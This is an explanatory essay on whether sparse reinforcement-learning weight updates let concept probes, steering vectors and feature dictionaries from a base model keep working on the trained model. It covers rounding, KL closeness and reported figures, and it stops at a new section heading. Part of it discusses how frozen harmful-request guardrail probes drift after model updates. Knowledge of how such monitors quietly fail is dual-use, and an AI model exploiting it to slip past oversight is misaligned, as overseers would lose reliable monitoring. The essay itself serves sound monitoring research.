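# Whether sparse parameter updates from reinforcement learning imply stable concept directions in a model's activations

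## Weights, activations and the inference in question

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of stored numbers that training adjusts. Running the model also produces activations, which are intermediate numbers that vary with the prompt. Researchers have found that many properties of a text, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is true, correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations, and they have used those directions to monitor and control models.

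Such a tool is built for one version of a model, and developers keep training. Reinforcement learning, often the last stage, rewards a model for good answers. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that it changes unusually few of the weights, about 5% to 30%. Since most weights stay the same, the old tools may still work, but that depends on how weights, activations and directions are related.

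### From weights to activations

An activation is a vector, or list of numbers, and a weight matrix is a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. Each row of the matrix produces one output number, which is the sum of the row's weights multiplied by the input numbers in the same positions. For example, if the matrix has rows (1, −1) and (0, 2) and the input is (4, 2), the first row gives 1·4 − 1·2 = 2 and the second gives 0·4 + 2·2 = 4, so the output is (2, 4). Real models use matrices with thousands of rows and columns and apply nonlinear functions between the multiplications, but most of their weights are in matrices that work this way.

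A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, stacks dozens of layers of such operations. The residual stream connects them. For each token, the stream starts as an embedding, a vector that represents the token. Each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 coordinates. A "direction" always refers to a chosen layer, and usually to a chosen token, often the last one of the prompt.

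The coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and rotating every matrix connected to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A model's behaviour therefore does not determine where in activation space a concept lies.

### Concept directions and probes

To find a direction for harmful requests, for example, a researcher runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model and records the activations. The simplest estimate of the direction is the mean difference, d = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the average activation on the harmful prompts and μ₋ is the average on the harmless ones.

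A linear probe is a classifier on the same activations. It gives an activation x the score s = w·x + b and flags x when s passes a threshold. The vector of probe weights, w, is the probe's direction, and b is an offset. Probes are usually fitted with logistic regression, which converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, normally with a penalty that keeps w short.

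A two-dimensional example shows how the two estimates can differ. Suppose the negative examples have activations (−2, −2), (0, 0) and (2, 2), and the positive ones (0, −2), (2, 0) and (4, 2). The means are (0, 0) and (2, 0), so d = (2, 0), which points along the first coordinate. Along that coordinate, the negatives lie at −2, 0 and 2 and the positives at 0, 2 and 4, so a cut at 1, halfway between the means, misclassifies two of the six examples. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first separates the classes completely, giving 0 for every negative and 2 for every positive. When a straight line can separate the classes, logistic regression with a weak enough penalty tends towards the line with the widest margin. In this example, w then points along (1, −1), 45° away from d.

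Both classes vary along the diagonal (1, 1), perhaps because some prompts are longer than others, and the probe tilts to cancel this nuisance variation. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes the same geometry for true and false statements. It also corrects the mean difference d by multiplying it by the inverse of the within-class covariance, which tilts the boundary in much the same way.

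The standard measure of how well scores separate two classes is the AUC, or AUROC, which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. It doesn't require a threshold. In the example, the mean difference scores the positive example higher in 7 of the 9 possible pairs, for an AUC of 0.78, and the probe does so in all 9, for an AUC of 1.

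"Concept direction" refers to both d and w, which have different uses. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes a direction that splits the activation space into two regions from a direction along which an activation would have to move for the model to treat the property as reversed. A classifier needs the first kind of direction, while an intervention needs the second.

The two directions are often close in trained models, but not always. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.98 or 0.99 for compassion in two models, but 0.80 for honesty in one of them, a Qwen model in which the classes overlapped more. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) measured an average of 0.85 over the layers of the small model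 Qwen3-0.6B, with a low of about 0.75 in middle layers where both directions already separated the classes almost perfectly. A cosine of 0.75 is an angle of roughly 40° between two good directions in one unchanged model, so a rotation reported after training means little unless the same method produced both directions.

When the model changes, a probe can be transferred or refitted. A transferred probe keeps everything from the starting model, including w, b and any rescaling of the coordinates. A refitted probe learns new parameters from the trained model's activations. A refitted probe that works well shows that the property is still linearly present, but not whether the old probe still works.

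### Steering vectors and feature dictionaries

A steering vector is added to a model's residual stream during a run to change what the model does. It is often a mean difference multiplied by a chosen strength. Its effect depends on the later layers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) sketches this in two dimensions, with a line marking where the model's answer switches. The angle between that line and the steering direction determines how far a vector of a given size moves the answer, and a vector parallel to the line has no effect.

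A sparse autoencoder is a learned dictionary of feature directions, usually many thousands of them. It represents each activation as a weighted sum of a few of these directions. Researchers try to infer what a feature means from the texts that activate it. They train the dictionary to reconstruct one model's activations, so it can fail on another model because the reconstruction is worse or because a feature no longer means the same thing.

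### Three kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate answers written by people or other models. It does this by raising the probability of each next token in those answers.

Preference methods train a model on comparisons between answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each prompt in the training data has a better and a worse answer, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The answers usually come from a dataset collected beforehand.

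In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes answers and an automatic check scores them, for instance by comparing a final number or running a program's tests. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, and a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer is then 0.75 above the average and each wrong answer is 0.25 below it. GRPO divides these differences by the spread of the group's rewards, then uses the results to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

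These stages often follow one another, so reinforcement learning often starts from a model that already follows instructions. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) describes the order in the open Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models as SFT, DPO, then RLVR. Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO as a reinforcement learning algorithm and include it in their 5% to 30% figure, so a result about "RL" in this literature may concern a model that never trained on its own answers.

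### Four kinds of stability

"The direction is stable" can mean at least four things:

- Ranking stability: the transferred probe still scores positive examples above negative ones. AUC measures this.
- Threshold stability: the old cut-off still flags about the same share of each class.
- Direction stability: the same method, applied to the trained model, gives a direction at a small angle to the old one. The angle is the rotation.
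- Steering stability: adding the old vector still changes behaviour in the same way and by a similar amount.

The six points from earlier are enough to distinguish these. Suppose the old probe score is the first coordinate minus the second, with a threshold of 1, and a later layer computes an answer score with the same weights, (1, −1). Adding the steering vector (2, 0) then raises the answer score by 2. The table shows what four different changes in training would do.

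| Change in training | AUC of old probe | Old threshold flags | Rotation of mean difference | Effect of old steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | the 3 positives | 0° | +2 |
| Every activation moves by (1.5, 0) | 1 | all 6 | 0° | +2 |
| Only the positives move, by (2, 2) | 1 | the 3 positives | 27° | +2 |
| Later layer's weights become (0, −1) | 1 | the 3 positives | 0° | 0 |
| Every activation and the later layer's weights flip sign | 0 | none | 180° | −2 |

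The first three changes each break one kind of stability and leave the others intact. The uniform shift breaks the threshold, because every negative now scores 1.5. Moving the positives along the diagonal rotates the mean difference but doesn't change the old probe's scores, which don't depend on position along the diagonal. Changing one weight in a later layer stops the steering vector from working but doesn't affect the probe, because the change cannot alter activations in earlier layers. The last change is an extreme case of the rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe. It breaks all four kinds of stability without changing the model's answers.

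Real models show milder versions of this. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) froze probes for harmful prompts, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaced the underlying model with a later public version. In the worst of 18 main comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while no AUC changed by more than 0.0058. Most of those updates combined several kinds of training, so the result does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

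There is also evidence that a model can get worse at using information that probes can still decode from its activations. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracks an OLMo-3 7B model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's recall of information in its prompt fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while refitted probes for that information showed no detectable trend. Probes alone would have missed the decline in recall, though their result doesn't prove that the information stayed constant, and the test did not include steering.

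### The inference, step by step

Written out, the argument from sparse updates to reusable tools runs as follows.

1. Reinforcement learning changes few of the stored weights.
2. So the computation changes little.
3. So the activations on a given prompt move little.
4. So concept directions stay where they were.
5. So probes, steering vectors and dictionaries from the starting model still work.

Step 1 can be checked empirically by comparing the weights before and after training. The update sparsity is the fraction of entries that match. It depends on the number format, because rounding can hide small changes.

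As stated here, steps 2 and 3 are mathematical claims that one quantity limits another. Proving them would require bounding the change in activations using only the number of changed weights. If that number is not enough, the argument needs further facts, such as the size of the changes and the inputs the changed weights receive. Alternatively, one can run the same prompts through both models and compare their activations. Step 3 then becomes an empirical finding about those prompts and those two models, and the argument no longer depends on sparsity.

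Step 4 is partly sound mathematically. Let ‖d‖ be the distance between the two class means. If no activation moves by more than ε, neither mean does, so the difference between them changes by at most 2ε. If 2ε is smaller than ‖d‖, the direction rotates by at most arcsin(2ε/‖d‖). With means 10 units apart and no activation moving more than 0.5, the rotation is at most about 6°. With means only 1.5 units apart, the same movement could rotate the direction by over 40°. The movement therefore has to be small relative to the distance between the means, and the direction of a weakly represented concept tolerates less movement than that of a strongly represented one.

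Step 5 is also empirical, and it is a separate question for each tool. For probes, Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, calls it the preserved-representation assumption. This is the assumption that the new model keeps the old representation closely enough that a fixed linear classifier still separates the classes. A steering vector also requires the later layers to respond to it as they did in the old model.

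The steps are one argument for the conclusion, and a tool can still work when one of them fails. When only the positive points moved in the six-point example, the mean difference rotated by 27°, but the old probe still classified every point correctly. A counterexample to step 2 or step 4 therefore removes a reason to trust the old tools but doesn't show that they no longer work.

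## The case that sparse updates leave concept directions in place

The claim that reinforcement learning changes few of a model's weights rests mainly on work that Mukherjee and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They compared public models weight by weight before and after a stage of training, then trained their own models to find out why so many weights stayed the same. A serious case for reusing old tools can start from these results, but it needs several more steps to show that probes still work when most weights are unchanged, and different researchers have argued for different steps.

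### How many weights change

Let θ⁰ and θ¹ be the lists of a model's n weights before and after training. Mukherjee and colleagues define the update sparsity as

sparsity = 1 − ‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖₀ / n,

where ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero. Only the update is sparse, and the trained model itself is as dense as before.

The models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps two to three significant decimal digits. A weight counts as unchanged if its values before and after training differ by at most 10⁻⁵. Neighbouring bf16 numbers above about 0.002 in magnitude are more than 10⁻⁵ apart, so the tolerance matters only for smaller weights. The table shows the share of weights unchanged under this tolerance and a much stricter one. GRPO, PRIME and PPO train on answers that the model writes during training, while DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO use a fixed set of better and worse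 answers.

| Algorithm | Trained model | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% | not reported |
| PRIME | Eurus-2 7B | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 70B | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | 96.0% | 71.8% |
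| ORPO | Mistral-ORPO beta | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B | 86.5% | 79.5% |

In the main comparison, between 68.5% and 96.0% of each model's weights stay the same, although the paper's appendix includes a second ORPO model at 53.2%. The most striking case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, where 86% of the weights stayed the same even though DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model for more than 8,000 steps. A stricter tolerance lowers some figures a lot, for example from 80.8% to 52.5% for the PPO model, but over half of the weights stay the same in every model tested this way. One objection to the measure is that rounding to bf16 can hide further small changes.

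After SFT, by contrast, only 6% to 15% of the weights were unchanged. This comparison is between successive stages of public training pipelines, which differ in data and settings as well as method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. However, a later paper, *Sparsity Curse* (2026), also reports fewer changed weights after RLVR than after SFT at bf16 precision, regardless of the RL algorithm.

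### Training only the changed weights

A weight might matter during training even if it ends where it began. To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model normally and recorded which weights had changed by the end. They then repeated the training from the same starting model, with the same data, settings and number of steps, but froze every weight that had not changed the first time.

The restricted runs did at least as well as the full ones. With DPO, average accuracy on a set of reasoning tests was 41.9%, compared with 40.3% for full training. With PRIME, accuracy on the maths benchmark MATH500 was 72.2%, compared with 69.8%. The resulting weights were also close to those from full training. Within the usual tolerance, 94.0% matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and all matched within 10⁻⁴.

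This is good evidence that the frozen weights matter little to what the model learns. But frozen weights match automatically, so the overall match overstates how closely the trained weights agree. If the PRIME run left 77% of the weights unchanged, as in the public PRIME model, then all the mismatches fall among the other 23%, and about four in ten of those trained weights ended up more than 10⁻⁵ apart. The paper also doesn't report how many of the starting model's weights are within 10⁻⁴ of the trained model's. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much a perfect match at 10⁻⁴ means.

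### Which weights change

Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar share of changed weights in almost every layer and every type of matrix, though *Sparsity Curse* reports that most updates occur in the middle layers. The clear exception is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before a layer processes it. Its learned scaling factors hardly change. This helps the case for old tools, because changing a factor would rescale a whole coordinate and so affect every concept that uses that coordinate.

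The paper also reports the rank of each matrix of changes, which is the number of independent directions that the matrix can write to. In four models the average was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. A matrix can have few nonzero entries and still have full rank. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has full rank if every entry on its diagonal is nonzero and all the others are zero, although more than 99.9% of its entries are zero. The high rank counts against the claim that the updates leave most directions unchanged.

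Different training runs tend to change many of the same weights. In two DPO runs on the same starting model with different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other. Each run changed 36.7% of all weights, so chance alone would give an overlap of 36.7%. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, 59.1% of the weights changed by DPO also changed under PRIME, compared with 23.0% expected by chance. Of the weights changed by PRIME, 33.2% also changed under DPO, compared with 12.9% expected by chance.

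Later work casts doubt on the idea that sparse updates reveal a particular set of adjustable weights in pretrained models, with stable knowledge held in the rest. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) ran RLVR on only a randomly chosen 1% of a model's weights. In Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, nearly all of the 20 random choices did as well as full training or better, even though any two choices had almost no weights in common. RLVR can therefore work by changing weights other than the ones it normally changes. The restricted runs also used a learning rate 100 times higher than full training did, so changing fewer weights does not necessarily make the total change smaller.

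### Why the updates are sparse

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on in-distribution data, meaning answers the model was already fairly likely to give. Methods such as GRPO do this by design, and DPO can come close if developers first run SFT on the same data.

The intuition is that training pushes the next token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, and one with 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. This is only a rough guide to how far weights move, because common optimisers rescale the pushes before applying them.

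The best evidence comes from cases that separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the type of data. In rejection sampling, the model writes many answers and developers use only the correct ones for SFT. This left 91.2% of the weights unchanged in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and a version that repeats the process left 69.4% unchanged. DPO on out-of-distribution answers left only about 7% or 8% unchanged. The label "reinforcement learning" is therefore a poor guide to sparsity, and someone deciding whether to reuse a probe should check where the training answers came from.

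Other factors explained less of the sparsity. Many RL algorithms penalize the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, using a measure based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a GRPO experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Clipping large gradients also had little effect. Longer training reduced the sparsity at first, but in a PRIME run the sparsity levelled off at around 80%.

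### From inherited weights to working tools

Suppose training changes a weight matrix W to W + Δ, where most entries of Δ are zero. For an input x, the output becomes Wx + Δx, the old output plus a correction. On this view, a model trained by reinforcement learning is the starting model plus a set of corrections, so its concept directions should mostly remain where they were after pretraining.

A large rotation of the whole residual stream, as in the example from Elhage and colleagues, would change nearly every entry of every matrix that reads from the stream. An update that leaves 80% of the entries unchanged can't do this, although it could still rotate a fifth of the coordinates among themselves. The trained model therefore probably uses much the same coordinate system as before, which a probe trained before the update needs in order to work. Individual concepts may still have moved within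 that system, because the corrections Δx can shift the activations for some prompts more than for others.

A second argument is that reinforcement learning seems to rely on features the starting model already has. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) studied this with hybrid models. The researchers fitted a few steering vectors in a starting model, one for each kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. The starting model then wrote the answers, while activations from the trained model determined when to add each vector. If the trained model had mainly learned when to use existing abilities, the hybrid should do nearly as well as the trained model.

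For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the starting and trained models on maths problems, while steering only 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models that had learned by SFT from a stronger model's answers, the hybrids closed about 11% of the gap. Replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the starting model. These results are strong evidence that the starting model already had usable directions for the behaviours that reinforcement learning brings out. But Venhoff and colleagues fitted the vectors to predict the trained model's tokens and added them only to the starting model. Reusing a tool depends on the same vectors still working in the trained model, which they didn't test.

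There is also reason to expect little pressure on a model to rebuild its features. GRPO compares rewards within a group of answers to the same prompt, so if all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the rewards produce no update. The model therefore learns only from problems it already solves some of the time, presumably with features it already has. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at 29 maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

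Comparisons with SFT also suggest that reinforcement learning leaves concept directions in place. Rajani, Gema and colleagues, in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, trained one model on the same maths problems with both methods and concluded that GRPO amplifies existing capabilities while SFT replaces them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, also used matched data and found more restrained feature changes after reinforcement learning. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the related argument that the useful changes to outputs affect a small share of tokens, and that the starting model's uncertainty predicts which ones.

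How much this protects a given concept depends on what the training rewards. If a model needs a concept to earn reward, moving its direction would be hard, because every later matrix that uses the direction would have to change too. But a reward for solving maths problems gives the model no incentive either to rebuild or to preserve the representation of harm that a probe for harmful requests relies on. The pressure to build something new may also grow with longer training. When Du and colleagues continued one run for 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers, ignoring their format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they count as a modest gain in reasoning itself.

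The last step, from features to tools, is simplest for probes. If training moves a prompt's activation by a vector δ, the score from an old probe with weights w changes by w·δ, which is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖ in magnitude. An activation far from the probe's boundary can therefore move somewhat without changing the predicted label. In the six-point example, every point is about 0.7 from the boundary, so a shorter movement can't cause an error. Small activation changes are not enough to ensure that steering vectors and feature dictionaries still work, because these also depend on the later layers and on what each feature means. Inherited weights make it more plausible that all these tools still work, but only if the corrections are small for the inputs that matter.

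### Who makes the argument

No published work appears to make the whole argument that probes, steering vectors and dictionaries keep working after reinforcement learning because its updates are sparse. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning preserves pretrained capabilities better than SFT, "possibly by updating substantially fewer parameters". They offer this as a possible explanation for other people's findings and don't test any of these tools. Venhoff and colleagues make the most direct case for inherited features, but they base it on the hybrid models rather than on how many weights changed.

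Balashov (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, is less cautious and claims that this training leaves "most weights (and thus knowledge) unchanged". This assumes that knowledge is stored weight by weight, which the evidence doesn't establish. The preprint is also not an independent replication. Its average ranks, its overlap percentages and its accuracies for the restricted runs match those of Mukherjee and colleagues to the decimal place, yet its reference list omits their paper. It also wrongly expands GRPO as "Gated PPO".

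Tsatsos comes closest to linking sparse updates with probes. In a preliminary check for the study of transferred probes, models trained by reinforcement learning had almost the same activations as their starting models, and Tsatsos notes that this agrees with the finding of sparse updates. But the study excludes those models because a model that has barely changed can't be used to test whether a probe still works after a model changes. It therefore draws no conclusion about probes after reinforcement learning.

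## The case that closeness to the old policy, not sparsity, does the preserving

An update that changes few weights usually also changes them by small amounts, so much of the evidence for sparse updates is also evidence for small ones. On a rival account, the small size of the changes preserves the model, not their sparsity. Reinforcement learning keeps a model's policy, the probabilities it gives to possible answers, close to what it was before, and rounding then hides many of the small weight changes.

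### How rounding hides small steps

The bf16 format stores 7 fraction bits, so it has 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, and the spacing grows with the size of the number. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are 1/64 ÷ 128, or about 0.00012, apart. Its stored value changes only if training moves it by more than half that distance, about 0.00006.

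Single steps in reinforcement learning are much smaller than this. Most language-model training uses a version of Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of each weight's gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with that weight) by the gradient's recent typical size. A weight therefore rarely moves much further than the learning rate in one step, however large its gradient. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, one step moves a weight of 0.02 about a twentieth of the distance it needs to move.

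Training software usually keeps a master copy of the weights in float32, a format with 23 stored fraction bits, and rounds it to bf16 to run the model. Steps too small to change the bf16 value still add up in the master copy. The table shows how many steps of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the same direction it takes to change the stored value of a weight that starts exactly on a bf16 number.

| Weight | Distance to the next larger bf16 number | Steps needed |
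|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 82 |
| 1.0 | 0.0078 | 1,303 |

Real steps don't all point the same way. If their signs were random, the net distance moved would grow with the square root of the number of steps, and a weight of 0.02 would typically need about 400 steps instead of 21.

The last row may explain why reinforcement learning hardly changes the scaling factors in layer normalisation. These factors usually start at 1 before pretraining. One that is still near 1 would need over a thousand aligned steps to move up to the next bf16 value, and about half as many to move down. This explanation is inferred from the number format, but a partial check is consistent with it. *Sparsity Curse* reports that SFT almost never changes the normalisation layers either, although it changes most other weights, which suggests that the cause is not specific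 to reinforcement learning. Comparing the factors' float32 master copies before and after training would be a more direct test.

Some training software keeps no master copy, so updates too small to change a bf16 weight are permanently lost. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, studied this in supervised training of models that control robots. Without the copy, rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to bf16 weights at every check. In 40 public models trained this way, a median of 22% of the entries in six weight matrices were identical to those of the starting model. Supervised training can therefore also leave many weights unchanged for reasons unrelated to what the model needs to learn. Losing these updates hurt performance in one comparison at a low learning rate, where adding a master copy raised success on a robot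 task from 4.3% to 49.3%.

### The same update at different precisions

Reinforcement learning can leave most weights unchanged even when nearly all of them have nonzero gradients. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on maths problems, using GRPO for 400 steps. About 99% of the gradients were nonzero at each step, yet about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same.

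Most weights stay unchanged at each step mainly because of their size. In all five models, about 95% to 98% of weights were so large that a typical step could not change their bf16 values by itself. Some of these weights still change at each step because earlier steps have moved their master copies close to a rounding boundary. If the master copy of a 0.02 weight is at a random point between two boundaries, a step of 3 × 10⁻⁶ has about a 2.5% chance of crossing one. Many different weights can cross over hundreds of steps, so even if 99% are unchanged at each step, a much smaller share may be unchanged after the whole run.

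*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the same updates in several number formats. In a GRPO run on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the average step changed 99.5% of the float32 weights. After rounding, it changed 2.4% of the weights in fp16, 0.6% in bf16, which has three fewer fraction bits, and 0.07% in fp8, which is coarser still. Four other RL set-ups gave almost the same contrast between float32 and bf16. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) describes a training library that saves bandwidth by sending only the changed bf16 weights to the machines that generate answers.

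A bf16 model runs on its rounded weights, so a weight that rounds back to its old value really is unchanged in that model, and the sparsity is not a measurement error. To test whether the sparsity is responsible for anything else, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in float32. The resulting models performed identically to the bf16 models, but their weight updates were not sparse at all. This is the most direct evidence against treating sparsity as the cause of preservation, but it only covers performance, and two models that perform equally well can have different activations.

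*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) found a similar link between small updates and zeros in the open OLMo models. The DPO and RL stages each changed the weights by less than half a percent in overall size, and 39% of the entries in the DPO update and 52% in the RL update were exactly zero. A bf16 weight changes only if the update to it is at least about 0.2% to 0.4% of its value, so an update with an average size near that limit should lose many of its entries to rounding.

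Rounding could also explain why these updates have nearly full rank. Even if a float32 update had rank 1, rounding would add a slightly different error to each entry, so the stored update would almost certainly have full rank. Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates with every algorithm they compared, so rank doesn't distinguish reinforcement learning from SFT.

### A corrected count

Mukherjee and colleagues use a fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵, which treats some different bf16 numbers as equal. For example, 0.000001 and 0.000002 differ by less than the tolerance, although there are more than a hundred bf16 numbers between them. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead counts a weight as unchanged if its old and new values differ by at most 0.1% of the larger one. Neighbouring bf16 numbers always differ by more than that, so this is equivalent to checking whether the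 stored values are identical.

By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. The table gives some of the results.

| Starting model | Trained model | Training | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR | GRPO, maths | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder | GRPO, code | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL | GRPO, mixed tasks | 38.4% |
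| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL v2 | REINFORCE++, mixed tasks | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason RL | GRPO, maths | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason SFT | SFT, maths | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL | GRPO, maths | 91.7% |

ProRL is an unusually long run, with over 3,000 steps on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. It changed more than 60% of the model's weights, so an argument from sparsity, which relies on most weights staying the same, doesn't apply to it.

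Figures from different papers are hard to compare. For DeepScaleR, *Sparsity Curse* reports that 77.4% of weights were unchanged under the fixed tolerance, about 24 points more than Zhu and colleagues found. The tolerance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. It can hide a change only if the weight is smaller than about 0.002, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a related model of the same size, Miahi and Belilovsky found that 95% of weights were larger than 0.0016. The measurements may also differ in some other way, such as how the researchers converted the stored weights.

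Sparsity also tends to fall as training continues. *Sparsity Curse* finds that the share of unchanged weights gradually decreases during PPO training in models with 1 and 4 billion weights. Zhu and colleagues saw the same trend between steps 240 and 1,200 of one run. Rounding would produce this trend, since the master copies of the weights keep moving and more of them cross a rounding boundary. A slow, partly random drift might also look like a plateau, such as the one near 80% that Mukherjee and colleagues saw in their PRIME run.

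However, the number of steps doesn't reliably predict sparsity across models. Mukherjee and colleagues found 86% of weights unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, after more than twice as many steps as ProRL. The model's size, 671 billion weights, may be part of the reason. Hu and colleagues found the highest sparsity per step in another DeepSeek model of that size, and suggest that pretrained weights with larger magnitudes make more of the updates too small to change them.

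Raising the learning rate tests the rounding account more directly, because larger steps should cross rounding boundaries sooner. When Zhu and colleagues tried this, most of the sparsity disappeared. Developers usually can't raise the rate much, though. In Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs, learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made training unstable. Low learning rates may therefore explain both why reinforcement learning updates look sparse and why they change models gently.

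### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Shenfeld and colleagues measure closeness with the KL divergence. For a given prompt, this is the average of log(p₀/p) over the starting model's answers, where p₀ and p are the probabilities that the starting and trained models give to an answer. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability.

A small example shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the old policy. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.5, answer B 0.1 and answer C 0.4, and both A and B are correct. If reinforcement learning removed C and kept the ratio of A to B, their probabilities would become 0.83 and 0.17. An SFT dataset might contain only B, which would pull the model towards giving B every time. Both policies are always correct. The divergence defined above is infinite for both because neither ever gives C, but the reverse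 KL divergence, which averages log(p/p₀) over the new policy's answers, is 0.51 for the first policy and 2.30 for the second.

Every other policy that is always correct has a reverse divergence of at least 0.51 in this example. Shenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that, when rewards are 0 or 1 and some simplifying assumptions hold, reinforcement learning converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest reverse divergence from the starting policy, even without a penalty for moving away from it. One assumption is that the set of policies the model can represent is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. This may not hold for real language models. Their experiments, however, mainly use the divergence that averages over the starting model's answers.

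In the experiments, the researchers trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO with no KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept more of their performance on unrelated benchmarks. Across training methods and settings, the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted the loss of old abilities with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.71.

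The researchers also tested a small image classifier, where KL divergence from the starting policy predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96 and the reverse divergence with an R² of 0.93. Measures of weight change reached only 0.34 to 0.58, and measures of activation change did no better. The researchers also worked out which correct labels would keep the classifier closest to its starting policy, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that closeness to the starting policy matters more than the training method.

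On the science questions, they also compared methods that train on the model's own answers with methods that use answers from elsewhere. GRPO and a simpler method that trains only on the model's own correct answers both stayed close to the starting policy. SFT and SimPO, which used outside answers, moved further from it. Mukherjee and colleagues found the same split when they counted changed weights. Training on familiar answers seems to keep the policy close to where it started and, after rounding, to make the update sparse.

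KL divergence from the old policy measures only how much the outputs change. It would be zero in the earlier example where every activation and the later weights flipped sign, even though the old probe failed. There is no obvious reason for reinforcement learning to cause such an extreme change, but smaller changes in representation could also leave the outputs nearly the same. The divergence also depends on the prompts, so a low value on maths problems doesn't directly show that the model still represents harmful requests in the old way.

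### Three gates

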